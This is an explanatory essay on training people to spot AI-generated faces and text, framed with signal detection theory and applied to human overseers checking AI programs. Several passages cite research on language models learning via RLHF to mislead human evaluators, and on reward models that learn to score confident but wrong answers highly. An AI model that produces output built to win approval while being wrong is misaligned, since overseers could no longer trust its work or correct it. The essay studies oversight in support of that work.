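# What training people to spot AI-made media tells us about catching subtle AI errors

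## Two kinds of detection and how to score them

Someone viewing a portrait may have to decide whether it shows a real person or came from an image generator. A programmer reading a plausible program written by a language model has to decide whether it is correct. Psychologists have run experiments on judgements like the viewer's, and in some of them they have tried to train people to do better. Judgements like the programmer's fall to overseers, the people who evaluate an AI system's outputs to approve, correct or train it. Their job gets harder as the systems become more capable than they are. If training helps people judge portraits, it might help them check programs too, but that depends on how much the two tasks have in common.

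Researchers have studied both tasks in experiments. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people one face at a time for up to ten seconds and asked whether it was "real" or "not real". Half of the 160 faces were photographs from the website Flickr, and the other half came from StyleGAN3, an image generator. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave ten college students with Python experience a series of programming problems with a model's solutions, and allowed ten minutes for each to decide whether the solution was correct. The students could investigate by writing test cases and running the program on them, whereas the people judging faces could do little except look.

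### Who made it, and whether it is right

Provenance detection means judging whether a machine or a person made a text, image or recording. Flaw detection means judging whether an output is wrong or defective, whoever made it. People and language models can both write correct programs and broken ones, so knowing who wrote a program does not settle whether it works, or vice versa. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) make this point about news. A machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, but a test with only "real" and "fake" as answers treats it as misinformation. Readers on the researchers' study platform rate source and authenticity on separate scales.

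People can be good at flaw detection while doing no better than chance at provenance detection, even on the same items. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) analysed 697 people's answers to an online quiz about tweets. Twitter users had written half of the tweets, and GPT-3, an early large language model, had written the rest. Each half contained both accurate and false tweets, on subjects such as vaccines, 5G and the flat Earth. Participants correctly judged the truth of 78% of the accurate tweets and 91% of the false ones, but they were right about who wrote them only about half the time, as they would be by guessing. GPT-3 is obsolete, and many participants had probably met these falsehoods before, so the high scores on truth are weak evidence of how well people cope with subtle errors.

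Results for newer models are similar, but the gap is smaller. Loth, Kappes and Pahl reported in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) that readers of news items written by language models recognised the machine origin of 44.6% of the true items and 58.6% of the fake ones. The same readers judged truth correctly for 65.8% of the true items and 75.1% of the fake ones. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) concludes that judging the source and judging the content are functionally independent processes.

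That conclusion seems too strong. Readers in the news study named a machine more often when the story was false, perhaps because some took a false-sounding story as a sign of machine authorship. In the tweet study, authorship affected judgments of accuracy. Participants recognised accurate tweets as accurate 84% of the time when GPT-3 had written them and 72% when people had, and Spitale and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3's text was easier to read. The two questions are separate, but people's answers to them can affect each other. An overseer usually knows that a machine produced the output, so only the flaw question remains.

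### The learning loop

Training for both tasks follows the same loop: the learner is given an item, picks up a cue, makes a judgement, finds out the correct answer and adjusts. A cue is any property of the item that helps predict the correct answer, whether or not the learner consciously notices it.

The face training that Gray and colleagues devised takes about five minutes. Participants first saw synthetic faces with visible artefacts, the rendering faults that an image generator leaves. One face had a tooth in the exact middle of its mouth, and in another the hair met the face oddly. Participants then judged ten practice faces and learned after each one whether they had been right. This is feedback training, and it needs ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on the learner's opinion. With faces, the experimenters already have the correct answers because they know where each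 image came from.

For a program, the cue might be a line that reads past the end of a list, a fault that reviewers in the Wen study often looked for first. People working without a time limit designed the tests that established the ground truth in that study, an average of 34 per problem. Overseers outside an experiment often have no such tests, so they don't find out whether their judgements were right and have no feedback to adjust to.

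Experimenters can get around this by planting errors, so that they know where the errors are. But if the planted errors all look a little odd, learners will pick up on the oddness, which won't help them find errors that arise naturally. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of how people judge AI answers about articles, designed its incorrect answers so that superficial cues alone would not give them away.

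The last step of the loop, adjustment, is also easy to misread, because two different changes would lead a learner to catch more synthetic faces. After missing several, the learner may become better at telling them from real ones, or may just say "synthetic" more often.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s to study perception, separates these two changes. It assumes that each item leaves an impression of some strength, in this case how synthetic the face seems. The impressions are noisy, so some real faces seem more synthetic than some synthetic ones. The viewer sets a cut-off and answers "synthetic" whenever the impression is stronger than that. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impression from a synthetic face and the average impression from a real one. Response bias is a leaning towards one answer, which depends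 on where the viewer puts the cut-off.

Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate is the share of synthetic faces that the viewer calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real faces that the viewer calls synthetic. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(30%) is about −0.52. The formula assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of the same width. A d' of 0 means that the viewer cannot separate the classes at all. With no bias, a d' of 1 gives about 69% correct answers and a d' of 2 about 84%. A negative d' means that the viewer tends to get the classes the wrong way round, as untrained viewers with ordinary face-recognition skills did in the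 Gray study.

Suppose a course teaches people to spot synthetic faces, and a typical student judges 100 synthetic and 100 real faces before and after taking it.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (synthetic faces called synthetic) | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False alarms (real faces called synthetic) | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Correct answers overall | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
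| d' | 0 − (−0.52) = 0.52 | 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 |
| Response bias, c | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The students are no better at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The course has only moved their cut-off, so they now call both kinds of face synthetic more often. The organisers could still truthfully advertise that their students catch 70% of synthetic faces, up from 50%. The bottom row gives a common measure of bias, c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2, which is positive when students lean towards "real" and negative when they lean towards "synthetic".

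Overall accuracy can mislead too, though it happened to give the right answer in this example. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of about 2, and so does a person with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. If the classes are equally common, the first gets 84% of answers right and the second gets 74%. Accuracy is even more misleading when the classes are unequal. About 98% of the items in *Can Humans Tell?* came from machines, so a reader who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time without telling human and machine items apart.

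Published scores are easier to interpret when the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both known. In the tweet study, participants judged 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the human tweets to be machine-written, which gives a d' of 0 and a bias towards answering "human". When the same people judged truth, with false tweets as the signal, they had a 91% hit rate and a 22% false-alarm rate, for a d' of about 2.1. These values are rough because they come from group averages. The same calculation gives about 1.1 for truth judgements of the machine-written news items in *Interrupting the Chain*. The 44.6% and 58.6% for origin can't be converted to a d' because both are hit rates. Readers may have been better at recognising machine authorship in fake stories, or they may just have been more suspicious of fake stories whoever wrote them.

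People who are more familiar with fake news may be more suspicious without being better at detection. In these data, participants who reported more familiarity were somewhat more likely to suspect a machine (a correlation of 0.20), while the correlations with accuracy stayed below 0.12. However, *Can Humans Tell?*, by the same team and drawing on the same platform, reported a correlation of 0.35 between familiarity and accuracy about the source. The two analyses differ so much that it is hard to put much weight on either.

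Feedback training can change sensitivity and bias together. Gray and colleagues found that trained viewers had a higher d' and a weaker bias towards answering "real", and they treat these as separate effects. They also ran a version of the task that showed two faces side by side, exactly one of them synthetic. A general bias towards "real" cannot distort the score in that version, because the viewer has to pick one of the faces. Overseers rarely get such a comparison. A reviewer typically has a single program and does not know whether it contains a fault.

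### When a "false positive" is a miss

Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that the same measures apply to people who check AI systems. Sensitivity is how well an overseer detects errors, and response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error given some evidence of one. Langer and colleagues extend this to unfair outputs, where someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses.

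| | Judging portraits | Judging programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Calls a synthetic face synthetic | Rejects a wrong program |
| Miss | Calls a synthetic face real | Approves a wrong program |
| False alarm | Calls a real face synthetic | Rejects a correct program |
| Correct rejection | Calls a real face real | Approves a correct program |

One term from the research on AI training conflicts with this table. Wen and colleagues report a "human false positive rate", the share of wrong outputs that people judge correct, so their "positive" is an approval. In a detection study, a positive is a judgment that the output is flawed, so approving a wrong program is a miss and rejecting a correct one is a false positive. Readers who assume the term means the same thing in both literatures will compare opposite mistakes. "False approval rate" is a safer name for Wen and colleagues' measure, which equals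 one minus the hit rate.

We cannot tell from a false approval rate alone, or from any other single rate, whether reviewers have become worse at finding flaws or more lenient. Suppose reviewers used to approve 30% of wrong programs and now approve 50%. If they rejected 30% of correct programs both before and after, their d' has fallen from about 1.05 to 0.52, and they have become worse at finding flaws. If they used to reject 30% of correct programs and now reject only about 15%, their d' has not changed, and they have become more lenient. Better cues would help in the first case, and a stricter cut-off in the second.

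### Confidence, and training on approval

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated reviewer who is 75% confident in each of a hundred verdicts will be right about 75 times. Calibration differs from sensitivity, because a person who guesses on every item and admits it is perfectly calibrated but useless as a detector. Spitale and colleagues asked participants to rate their abilities from 1 to 5 before the quiz and again afterwards, but before showing them their results. Confidence in recognising false information rose from 3.05 to 3.49, while confidence in recognising AI text fell from about 2.7 to 1.7, so people had some sense of which task was going badly even without feedback. Wen and colleagues collected confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, but their bonus payments discouraged answers of 50%, and they warn against reading the figures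 as true probabilities.

In preference training, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, often by showing two answers and asking which is better. They then train the model to produce outputs that the raters, or a model that imitates them, score highly. When raters judge whether an answer is correct, they are doing flaw detection, and their mistakes become part of what the model learns from.

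Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every output during training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as the raters would. Its scores are two steps away from correctness, because the reward model stands in for the raters, who stand in for careful experts with unlimited time. If the raters tend to approve confident answers that contain a certain kind of mistake, the reward model is likely to learn the same tendency and give those answers high scores throughout training.

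## Training people to spot synthetic faces

Without training, people can hardly tell AI-generated media from the real thing. In the meta-analysis *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues pooled results from 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, on how well people detect deepfakes, meaning any AI-generated audio, images, text or video intended to pass as real. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with an interval of 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 53.2% for images and 57.3% for video, and both intervals also include 50%.

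The meta-analysis also puts the odds of detecting a deepfake at 0.64, which is a 39% chance and worse than guessing. If the odds count only deepfakes and the accuracy figures also count real items, a tendency to answer "real" could explain why the accuracy estimate is above 50% while the chance of detecting a deepfake is below it.

Average accuracy was higher when researchers had tried to help people, at 65.1% across 15 results (interval 55.2% to 74.5%). This average includes feedback training, but it also includes help from AI tools and caricatures that exaggerate a deepfake's distortions. Those last two don't change what a person can do unaided, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of training. The individual studies are more informative, and the ones on faces are similar enough to compare.

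### Why untrained viewers can do worse than guessing

In the experiment by Gray and colleagues, typical viewers without training called 31% of the synthetic faces "not real". Their average d' of −0.49 and average bias imply that they said the same of about 46% of the real faces. Since they called real faces "not real" more often than synthetic ones, they must have been picking up a difference between the two but misinterpreting which kind of face it indicated.

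In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found that people judged White synthetic faces to be human more often than photographs of actual people, both in an experiment with 124 adults and in a reanalysis of older data. They called this effect AI hyperrealism. Generators learn disproportionately from White faces, which may be why synthetic White faces are the most convincing.

The explanation draws on a psychological model of face perception that represents each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. The average face is at the center, and faces further from it are more distinctive. Real faces cluster around the middle of each dimension, so a large collection of photographs contains many ordinary noses and few unusual ones.

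The StyleGAN generators behind most of this research learn from such collections of photographs. They are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces faces and a second classifies images as generated or real. Training adjusts the first until the second can no longer distinguish its faces from photographs. Miller and colleagues argue that these algorithms favour the most common features in their training data and may exaggerate how common they are. The resulting faces tend to be symmetrical, well proportioned and vaguely familiar, but not memorable. Viewers take familiarity and good proportions as signs of a real person and suspect faces that look memorable or a bit odd, although the opposite rule would work better with these generators.

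Viewers do seem to notice the right cues. Miller and colleagues asked participants which attributes they had used to decide, then trained a machine-learning classifier on those attributes. The classifier sorted the faces with 94% accuracy, according to the University of Southampton, where researchers later built a training course on this result. The participants had noticed useful cues but did not know whether each one indicated a real or a synthetic face. Those who made the most errors were also the most confident, so viewers like these need to see correct answers to learn that they are making mistakes.

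### Teaching people to find rendering faults

Artefact training leaves these impressions alone and points out rendering faults for the viewer to look for instead. Some courses add practice with feedback.

Nightingale and Farid (2022) ran an early test of such training with faces from StyleGAN2. Each participant classified 128 faces, half of them real. Those who first saw a short tutorial on artefacts, and then learned after each face whether they had been right, reached 59% accuracy, about ten points above untrained participants. Their accuracy did not improve during the task. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, take this as a sign that the feedback had little effect, which would mean that most of the gain came from the tutorial.

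Bray and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of training people to spot synthetic faces. One group looked at synthetic faces labelled as synthetic, a second read advice at the start about rendering faults, and a third read the same advice and got reminders during the test. All three groups scored around 60%, and an untrained group scored 51%, but Gray and colleagues report that the differences were not statistically significant. We also can't tell from accuracy alone whether a tutorial has changed people's sensitivity to the difference between real and synthetic faces or their cut-off for calling a face synthetic.

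In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 people to a training session or an optional five-minute coffee break halfway through a test of 32 faces. Trainees learned to check a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and then studied examples of faults such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge into the skin. In the second half of the test, they got 71.1% of the faces right, compared with 68.3% for the group offered the break. The difference of 2.79 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

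The differences between the groups are much larger when real and synthetic faces are scored separately. Trained participants recognised 79.1% of the synthetic faces, compared with 58.3% for untrained participants, but they also mistook more of the real faces for synthetic ones (36.8%, compared with 21.6%). These group averages give a d', which measures how well people told the two kinds of face apart, of about 1.15 with training and 0.99 without. The bias measure c was −0.24 with training and +0.29 without, so the course mainly moved people from favouring "real" to favouring "synthetic".

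Outside an experiment, the training could do more harm than good. Half of the test faces were synthetic, but suppose that only 10 of every 1,000 profile pictures on a website are. If people performed as they did in the test, a trainee would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly suspect about 365 real people, while someone without the training would catch about 6 and wrongly suspect about 214.

The course did help with some of the faces. Half of the synthetic faces came from a tool built on StyleGAN2, and half from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that makes an image by gradually removing noise. In the second half of the test, the untrained group caught 93% of the diffusion faces, which left little room for improvement, but only 24% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Trainees caught 63% of the StyleGAN2 faces. That figure would have been about 40% if the course had only made people readier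 to say "synthetic", so it also seems to have improved their ability to tell synthetic faces from real ones, with sensitivity (d') rising from about 0.1 to about 0.7. Each of these percentages is based on four images, and Rehman and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few.

Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why training on synthetic faces can make people worse at recognising real ones. They gave 237 people one of three kinds of training. Some studied artefacts in StyleGAN3 faces. Others saw a demonstration of how a generator creates a synthetic face, looking at three real faces and then pressing a button to see a synthetic one with similar features. The rest did both. Everyone judged 32 faces before training and 32 after each of two training sessions.

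After one training session, accuracy on synthetic faces rose from 52.0% to 71.3%, while accuracy on real faces fell from 64.0% to 59.2%. Sensitivity (d') therefore rose from about 0.4 to 0.8, and bias shifted from "real" to "synthetic". Chen and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice may account for part of the gain.

A second session did not help, and it may have harmed people who studied only artefacts. Their accuracy on real faces dropped from 59.1% to 54.0%, while the other groups stayed about the same. The drop was steepest among those who had started above the median, who recognised 75.8% of real faces before training, 62.1% after one session and 53.7% after both. Across everyone who studied only artefacts, overall accuracy fell from the first session to the second, but the fall was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the evidence of harm is only suggestive.

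Chen and colleagues attribute this bias to their artefact tutorial, which contained no real faces. Photographs of real people also have odd shadows and stray hairs, and someone who has studied only synthetic faces doesn't learn which oddities to ignore. Nightingale and Farid did not report this bias, perhaps because their feedback told participants which faces were real.

Gray and colleagues' five-minute course also included feedback. They tested it on typical viewers and on super-recognizers, who had to score at least two standard deviations above the mean on three tests of face memory and face matching. The trained and untrained groups were made up of different people.

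| | Typical viewers, untrained | Typical viewers, trained | Super-recognizers, untrained | Super-recognizers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 31% | 51% | 41% | 64% |
| False alarms (estimated from average d' and c) | 46% | 51% | 37% | 36% |
| d' | −0.49 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.74 |
| Response bias, c | +0.34 | 0.00 | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Correct when shown one real and one synthetic face | 42% | 48% | 54% | 64% |

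With training, both groups became more sensitive and no longer leaned towards answering "real". The gain was useful for super-recognizers, who caught many more synthetic faces with no apparent rise in false alarms. Typical viewers' sensitivity rose only to zero, meaning that synthetic faces no longer misled them but they still couldn't tell them from real ones. Reporting only that their hit rate rose from 31% to 51% would hide this.

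The bottom row is the best measure of sensitivity because bias cannot distort it. Training raised those scores by six points for typical viewers and ten for super-recognizers, which are smaller gains than the hit rates suggest.

Trained viewers also took longer over each face. In the single-face test, typical viewers went from 1.6 to 3.0 seconds and super-recognizers from 2.2 to 4.3. Some of the improvement could therefore come from looking more carefully rather than from knowing what to look for. Among trained typical viewers, the slower ones did somewhat better (correlation 0.32), but Gray and colleagues found no such link among super-recognizers.

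Training people to look for artefacts can only work while generators still leave them. Gray and colleagues point to earlier research on morphed passport photos, which blend several people's faces so that more than one person can use the same passport. Robertson and colleagues (2018) left blurred hair and jawlines in their morphs, and training improved detection. Kramer and colleagues (2019) removed those faults, taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin, and found that the training had no effect.

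### Correcting the overall impression

Super-recognizers gained about as much from artefact training as typical viewers did. They should have gained less if they had already been spotting artefacts, so their advantage probably comes from something else. In Dunn, White and colleagues' *Too good to be true*, 36 super-recognizers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a more motivated comparison group by 7%. They also relied less than other viewers on how familiar or memorable a face seemed, so they may be less prone to the misreading that Miller and colleagues described.

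People can apparently learn to avoid being fooled by synthetic faces. A researcher on a training project told the University of Aberdeen, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, that the team had started to get a feel for which faces looked synthetic just from working with the images.

Seabrooke, Pattni and colleagues at the University of Southampton built a course, DISCERN-AI, that tells people directly how to reinterpret what they notice. It takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts, which the university describes in *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026):

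- Some cues mislead people. A familiar, well-proportioned face is more likely to be synthetic than it seems, and a memorable one is more likely to be real.
- Some useful cues go unnoticed. Polished, high-quality images are more often synthetic, and quirky ones more often real.
- Some popular cues are useless. Smooth skin and smiling do not help to separate the two kinds of face.

The course also uses feedback training. In the University of Southampton's design for the project, learners see a mix of real and synthetic faces, guess which each one is, and then get the correct answer. Each block focuses on one feature and uses faces that show it strongly. A learner might see several very well-proportioned faces, call them real, and find out that most are synthetic.

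*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four preregistered experiments on the course, with 661 participants and StyleGAN2 faces. People performed below chance before the course and above chance after it. Comparison groups who did an unrelated task instead performed below chance. Seabrooke says that hits rose and false alarms fell. A change in bias moves both rates in the same direction, so sensitivity must have improved. This is a better result than in the Rehman study, where hits and false alarms both rose after the artefact course.

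Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) gave their learners much less instruction in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. In the main study, 45 people at the Australian National University rated around 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were synthetic, but not that synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical or less expressive. Participants had to work out these patterns themselves, and then took a test with new faces.

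One of the tests showed two human faces and one synthetic face, and asked which was synthetic, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Dawel, Mah and colleagues, in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, report that average accuracy rose from 40% before training to 80% afterwards. Everyone improved, and several people came close to 100%. As in the two-face test, a general readiness to say "synthetic" could not have raised anyone's score. Under a standard conversion for three-way choices, the two averages correspond to a d' of roughly 0.2 before training and 1.65 after, a much larger improvement than any of the artefact studies found.

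Two further studies support the result. People may do better on a test the second time just because it is familiar, so Dawel and colleagues ran a control study that tested people twice. They report that practice does not explain the gains. Researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online and got equally strong results. The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans* gives the improvement in both studies as 30%. This does not match a rise from 40% to 80%, and may refer to a different test or an average of several.

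In the Dawel study's training, according to The Martlet, each face appeared with a label, "human" or "AI", before the learner rated it. Learners never had to guess, so they did not get trial-by-trial feedback in the usual sense. But by rating about a hundred labelled examples, they could notice that, say, the symmetrical faces were usually synthetic. Guessing and being corrected is evidently not essential, at least for this task, though all of the successful courses told learners which faces were synthetic.

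People's confidence matched their accuracy only after the training. This matters because untrained people can be very sure of themselves even when they are badly wrong about synthetic faces, and someone who knows which of their judgements are unreliable can ask for help with those.

Dawel and colleagues describe training on specific artefacts as "largely ineffective". That understates the results of the Gray study, in which super-recognizers improved substantially, but typical viewers do seem to learn more from training on overall impressions. The comparison is not fair, however, because the Dawel training took half an hour to an hour and the Gray course took about five minutes. The Dawel participants also scored a little above chance before training, while typical viewers in the Gray study scored below it, although both studies used StyleGAN3 faces. A fairer comparison would give both kinds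 of training to similar people, for the same length of time and with the same test faces.

### Other generators, longer delays and video

A course on overall impressions teaches people whether each cue suggests a real or a synthetic face, and that can change from one generator to another. Dawel and colleagues trained and tested people on StyleGAN3 faces only, and they say the cues may differ for other models. They hope to adapt the method by replacing the training images but have no evidence yet that this works. They argue that the method should last because generators inherently tend to produce average faces, whereas developers can remove artefacts. That seems plausible for a generator that produces faces at random. It is less clear for a tool that takes written instructions, because a user can ask for a crooked nose and an awkward expression. Someone who had learned to trust distinctive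 faces would then be easier to fool than before the training.

Chen and colleagues ran the only test of transfer in these studies, and the result is more hopeful than they suggest. They trained people on StyleGAN3 faces, then tested them on StyleGAN3 faces and on StyleGAN2 faces chosen to have no obvious faults. Their figures imply that after one session, detection of StyleGAN2 faces rose from about 36% to 59%, and detection of StyleGAN3 faces from about 68% to 84%. False alarms rose by only five points, so a greater tendency to call faces fake cannot explain all of the improvement on StyleGAN2. The researchers saw a failure of transfer because participants did much worse on StyleGAN2 faces overall (50.5% against 78.3%), but most of that gap existed before the training. This was an easy test, though, because the two generators are closely related and learned from the same photographs.

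Little is known about how long the skill lasts. The Southampton team gave some of their participants a surprise test 20 days later, and those who had taken a shortened version of the course still performed above chance. Gray and colleagues tested people only straight after training, and it is not known whether the gains in the Dawel study persist.

Training can also help with images other than faces. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short interventions on 1,200 people in the United States: written tips, tips with example images, a game about spotting errors, practice with feedback but no tips, and an explanation of how generators work. The interventions improved accuracy on deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without making participants more suspicious of real images. So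 training need not cause the rise in false alarms that Rehman and colleagues found, even when it teaches people to look for errors.

Results for video conflict. Diel and colleagues concluded that interventions work especially well for video, but Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, found that viewers who received a list of detection strategies were no more accurate than those who did not. This may be because the meta-analysis includes AI support and feedback, which a list of strategies doesn't provide. Skill with still faces may also not carry over to video. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment in which super-recognizers were no better than ordinary viewers at detecting deepfake videos.

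## Training people to spot machine-written text

Machine-written text rarely contains flaws as visible as a misplaced tooth in a synthetic face, which a tutorial can point out. An early attempt to train readers to recognise machine-written text achieved little.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a human or a machine had written them. Readers got 57.9% right when the machine text came from GPT-2, an early language model. With its larger successor, GPT-3, they got 49.9% right, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. Both groups were sure of about half their answers, so the GPT-3 readers showed no sign of finding the task harder.

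Readers commented nearly twice as often on form, such as spelling and style, as on content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Some thought spelling mistakes or a formal tone suggested a human author, while others thought they suggested a machine. Many underestimated the model. One reader thought a machine could not have written GPT-3's passage about a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son.

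Clark and colleagues then trained 1,170 new readers before giving them the GPT-3 task. Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Others judged three practice passages and saw the correct answer and a short explanation after each. The rest practised on three pairs, each with one human-written and one machine-written passage. Accuracy was 52% with instructions, 55% with practice passages and 53% with pairs. Only the practice passages produced a statistically significant gain, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

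Part of that gain came with a change in bias. After very little practice (three examples), hits (machine texts called machine-written) rose from about 36% to 50%, and false alarms (human texts called machine-written) rose from about 35% to 39%, judging by the published shares of "human" answers. d' therefore rose from roughly 0 to 0.27, but readers also became more ready to suspect a machine. The share of answers they were sure of rose from 50% to 65%, so their confidence grew much more than their accuracy.

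### Feedback after every pair

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave people more practice and no advice about what to look for. They tested 254 native Czech speakers with an average age of 24. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the first 500 words of Czech texts, including fiction, blogs and speech, and had it continue each one in the same style. They then put about 100 words of the machine's continuation next to about 100 words of the original continuation.

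For each pair, participants said which passage was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the correct answer after every pair, while the rest got their results only at the end. Seventeen pairs counted towards the score, and three more were attention checks.

People who got feedback after each pair were right 65.1% of the time (95% interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for those who got none. As in the two-face test, a general tendency to suspect that text is machine-written could not have raised anyone's score. The averages correspond to a d' of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without.

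The 65.1% includes people's first attempts, so it understates how good they were by the end. Milička and colleagues modelled the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). In the feedback group, the natural logarithm of these odds rose by 0.053 per trial (interval 0.027 to 0.079). In the other group, it did not change significantly.

This slope gives an approximate learning curve. Suppose that the feedback group's average of 65.1%, a log-odds of 0.623, falls at the ninth of the 17 pairs. Then

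log-odds at pair n ≈ 0.623 + 0.053 × (n − 9)

The percentages below are arithmetic from this formula, not results that the researchers published.

| Pair | Estimated correct | With the lowest slope in the interval | With the highest slope in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| 9 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 13 | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| 17 | 74% | 70% | 78% |

The curve starts close to the average of the group without feedback, as it should if both groups began with the same ability. Its smooth shape is an assumption, and the actual scores jump around from trial to trial. If the curve continued, people would reach 90% after about 40 pairs, but they would probably tire first. Loth and colleagues found in *Can Humans Tell?* that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 news items and fell after about 30, when readers increasingly defaulted to "fake".

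Participants largely learned to rely less on bad rules. They found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume the easier passage was human. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the human passage seemed easier to read. With feedback, they were about three times as high, so people still used the rule, but less. Participants without feedback also expected machines to write static, formal prose. A few of them were consistently wrong, while no one in the feedback group was. Untrained viewers make a similar mistake when they take a well-proportioned synthetic face for a real one.

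The texts may have been unusually easy to learn from. The researchers set GPT-4o to choose the most probable next word every time, which tends to make text repetitive (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, 2024). In one pair, GPT-4o's passage has a mushroom expert say he loves mushrooms, then that he loves their smell, their shape and their colours. Someone who learned to spot this repetition might do worse at spotting text from a chatbot on its usual settings.

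### Confidence after feedback

Average confidence was about the same with feedback (4.2 out of 7) as without it (4.3), but it related to accuracy differently. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they were most confident, and at the top rating they were right less than half the time. In the fitted model, their odds of being right fell by more than half from the lowest rating to the highest.

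People who received feedback were more accurate than the others when they were confident, and the gap was largest at the top confidence rating. It is less certain that they became well calibrated. In the fitted model, their accuracy tended to rise with their confidence, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The safer conclusion is that feedback stopped confidence from being a sign of error.

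Even that caution would help a teacher who suspects a student of using a chatbot, because without feedback, the accusations the teacher felt surest about could be the least reliable. Readers in the Clark study did not become more cautious after three practice passages, perhaps because three are too few for people to learn how often they are wrong.

### People who learned by using chatbots

Some people are far better at spotting machine-written text than participants in the Czech study were on average, although no one set out to train them. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the rest from the same titles and subtitles.

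In a first batch of 60 articles, four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine-written ones and wrongly suspected 52% of the human-written ones. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used such models for writing and editing caught 93% and wrongly suspected 3%. These five went on to judge 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

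| Hits (false alarms) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, "humanized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| Reader 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| Reader 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Reader 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
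| Reader 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Individually, the five readers got about 91% of the articles right. They did better when they voted together because they noticed different things. One paid attention to names, for example, and another to whether quotations sounded natural. Almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah, but only one reader noticed.

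Selection explains part of this success. Only one of the first five freelancers did well, so Russell and colleagues recruited ten more who had worked as writers or editors, often used language models and had edited their output. These recruits judged five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the full first batch, where four of them scored at least 90%. Six of the ten did not qualify, so people with this background do not always have the skill.

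The readers' scores on the first batch are inflated because the researchers used that batch to choose them. The other four batches contained new articles, and the readers' majority vote was right about 239 of those 240. The researchers had selected people who were already good at the task, and lucky guesses on the first batch can't explain their later scores.

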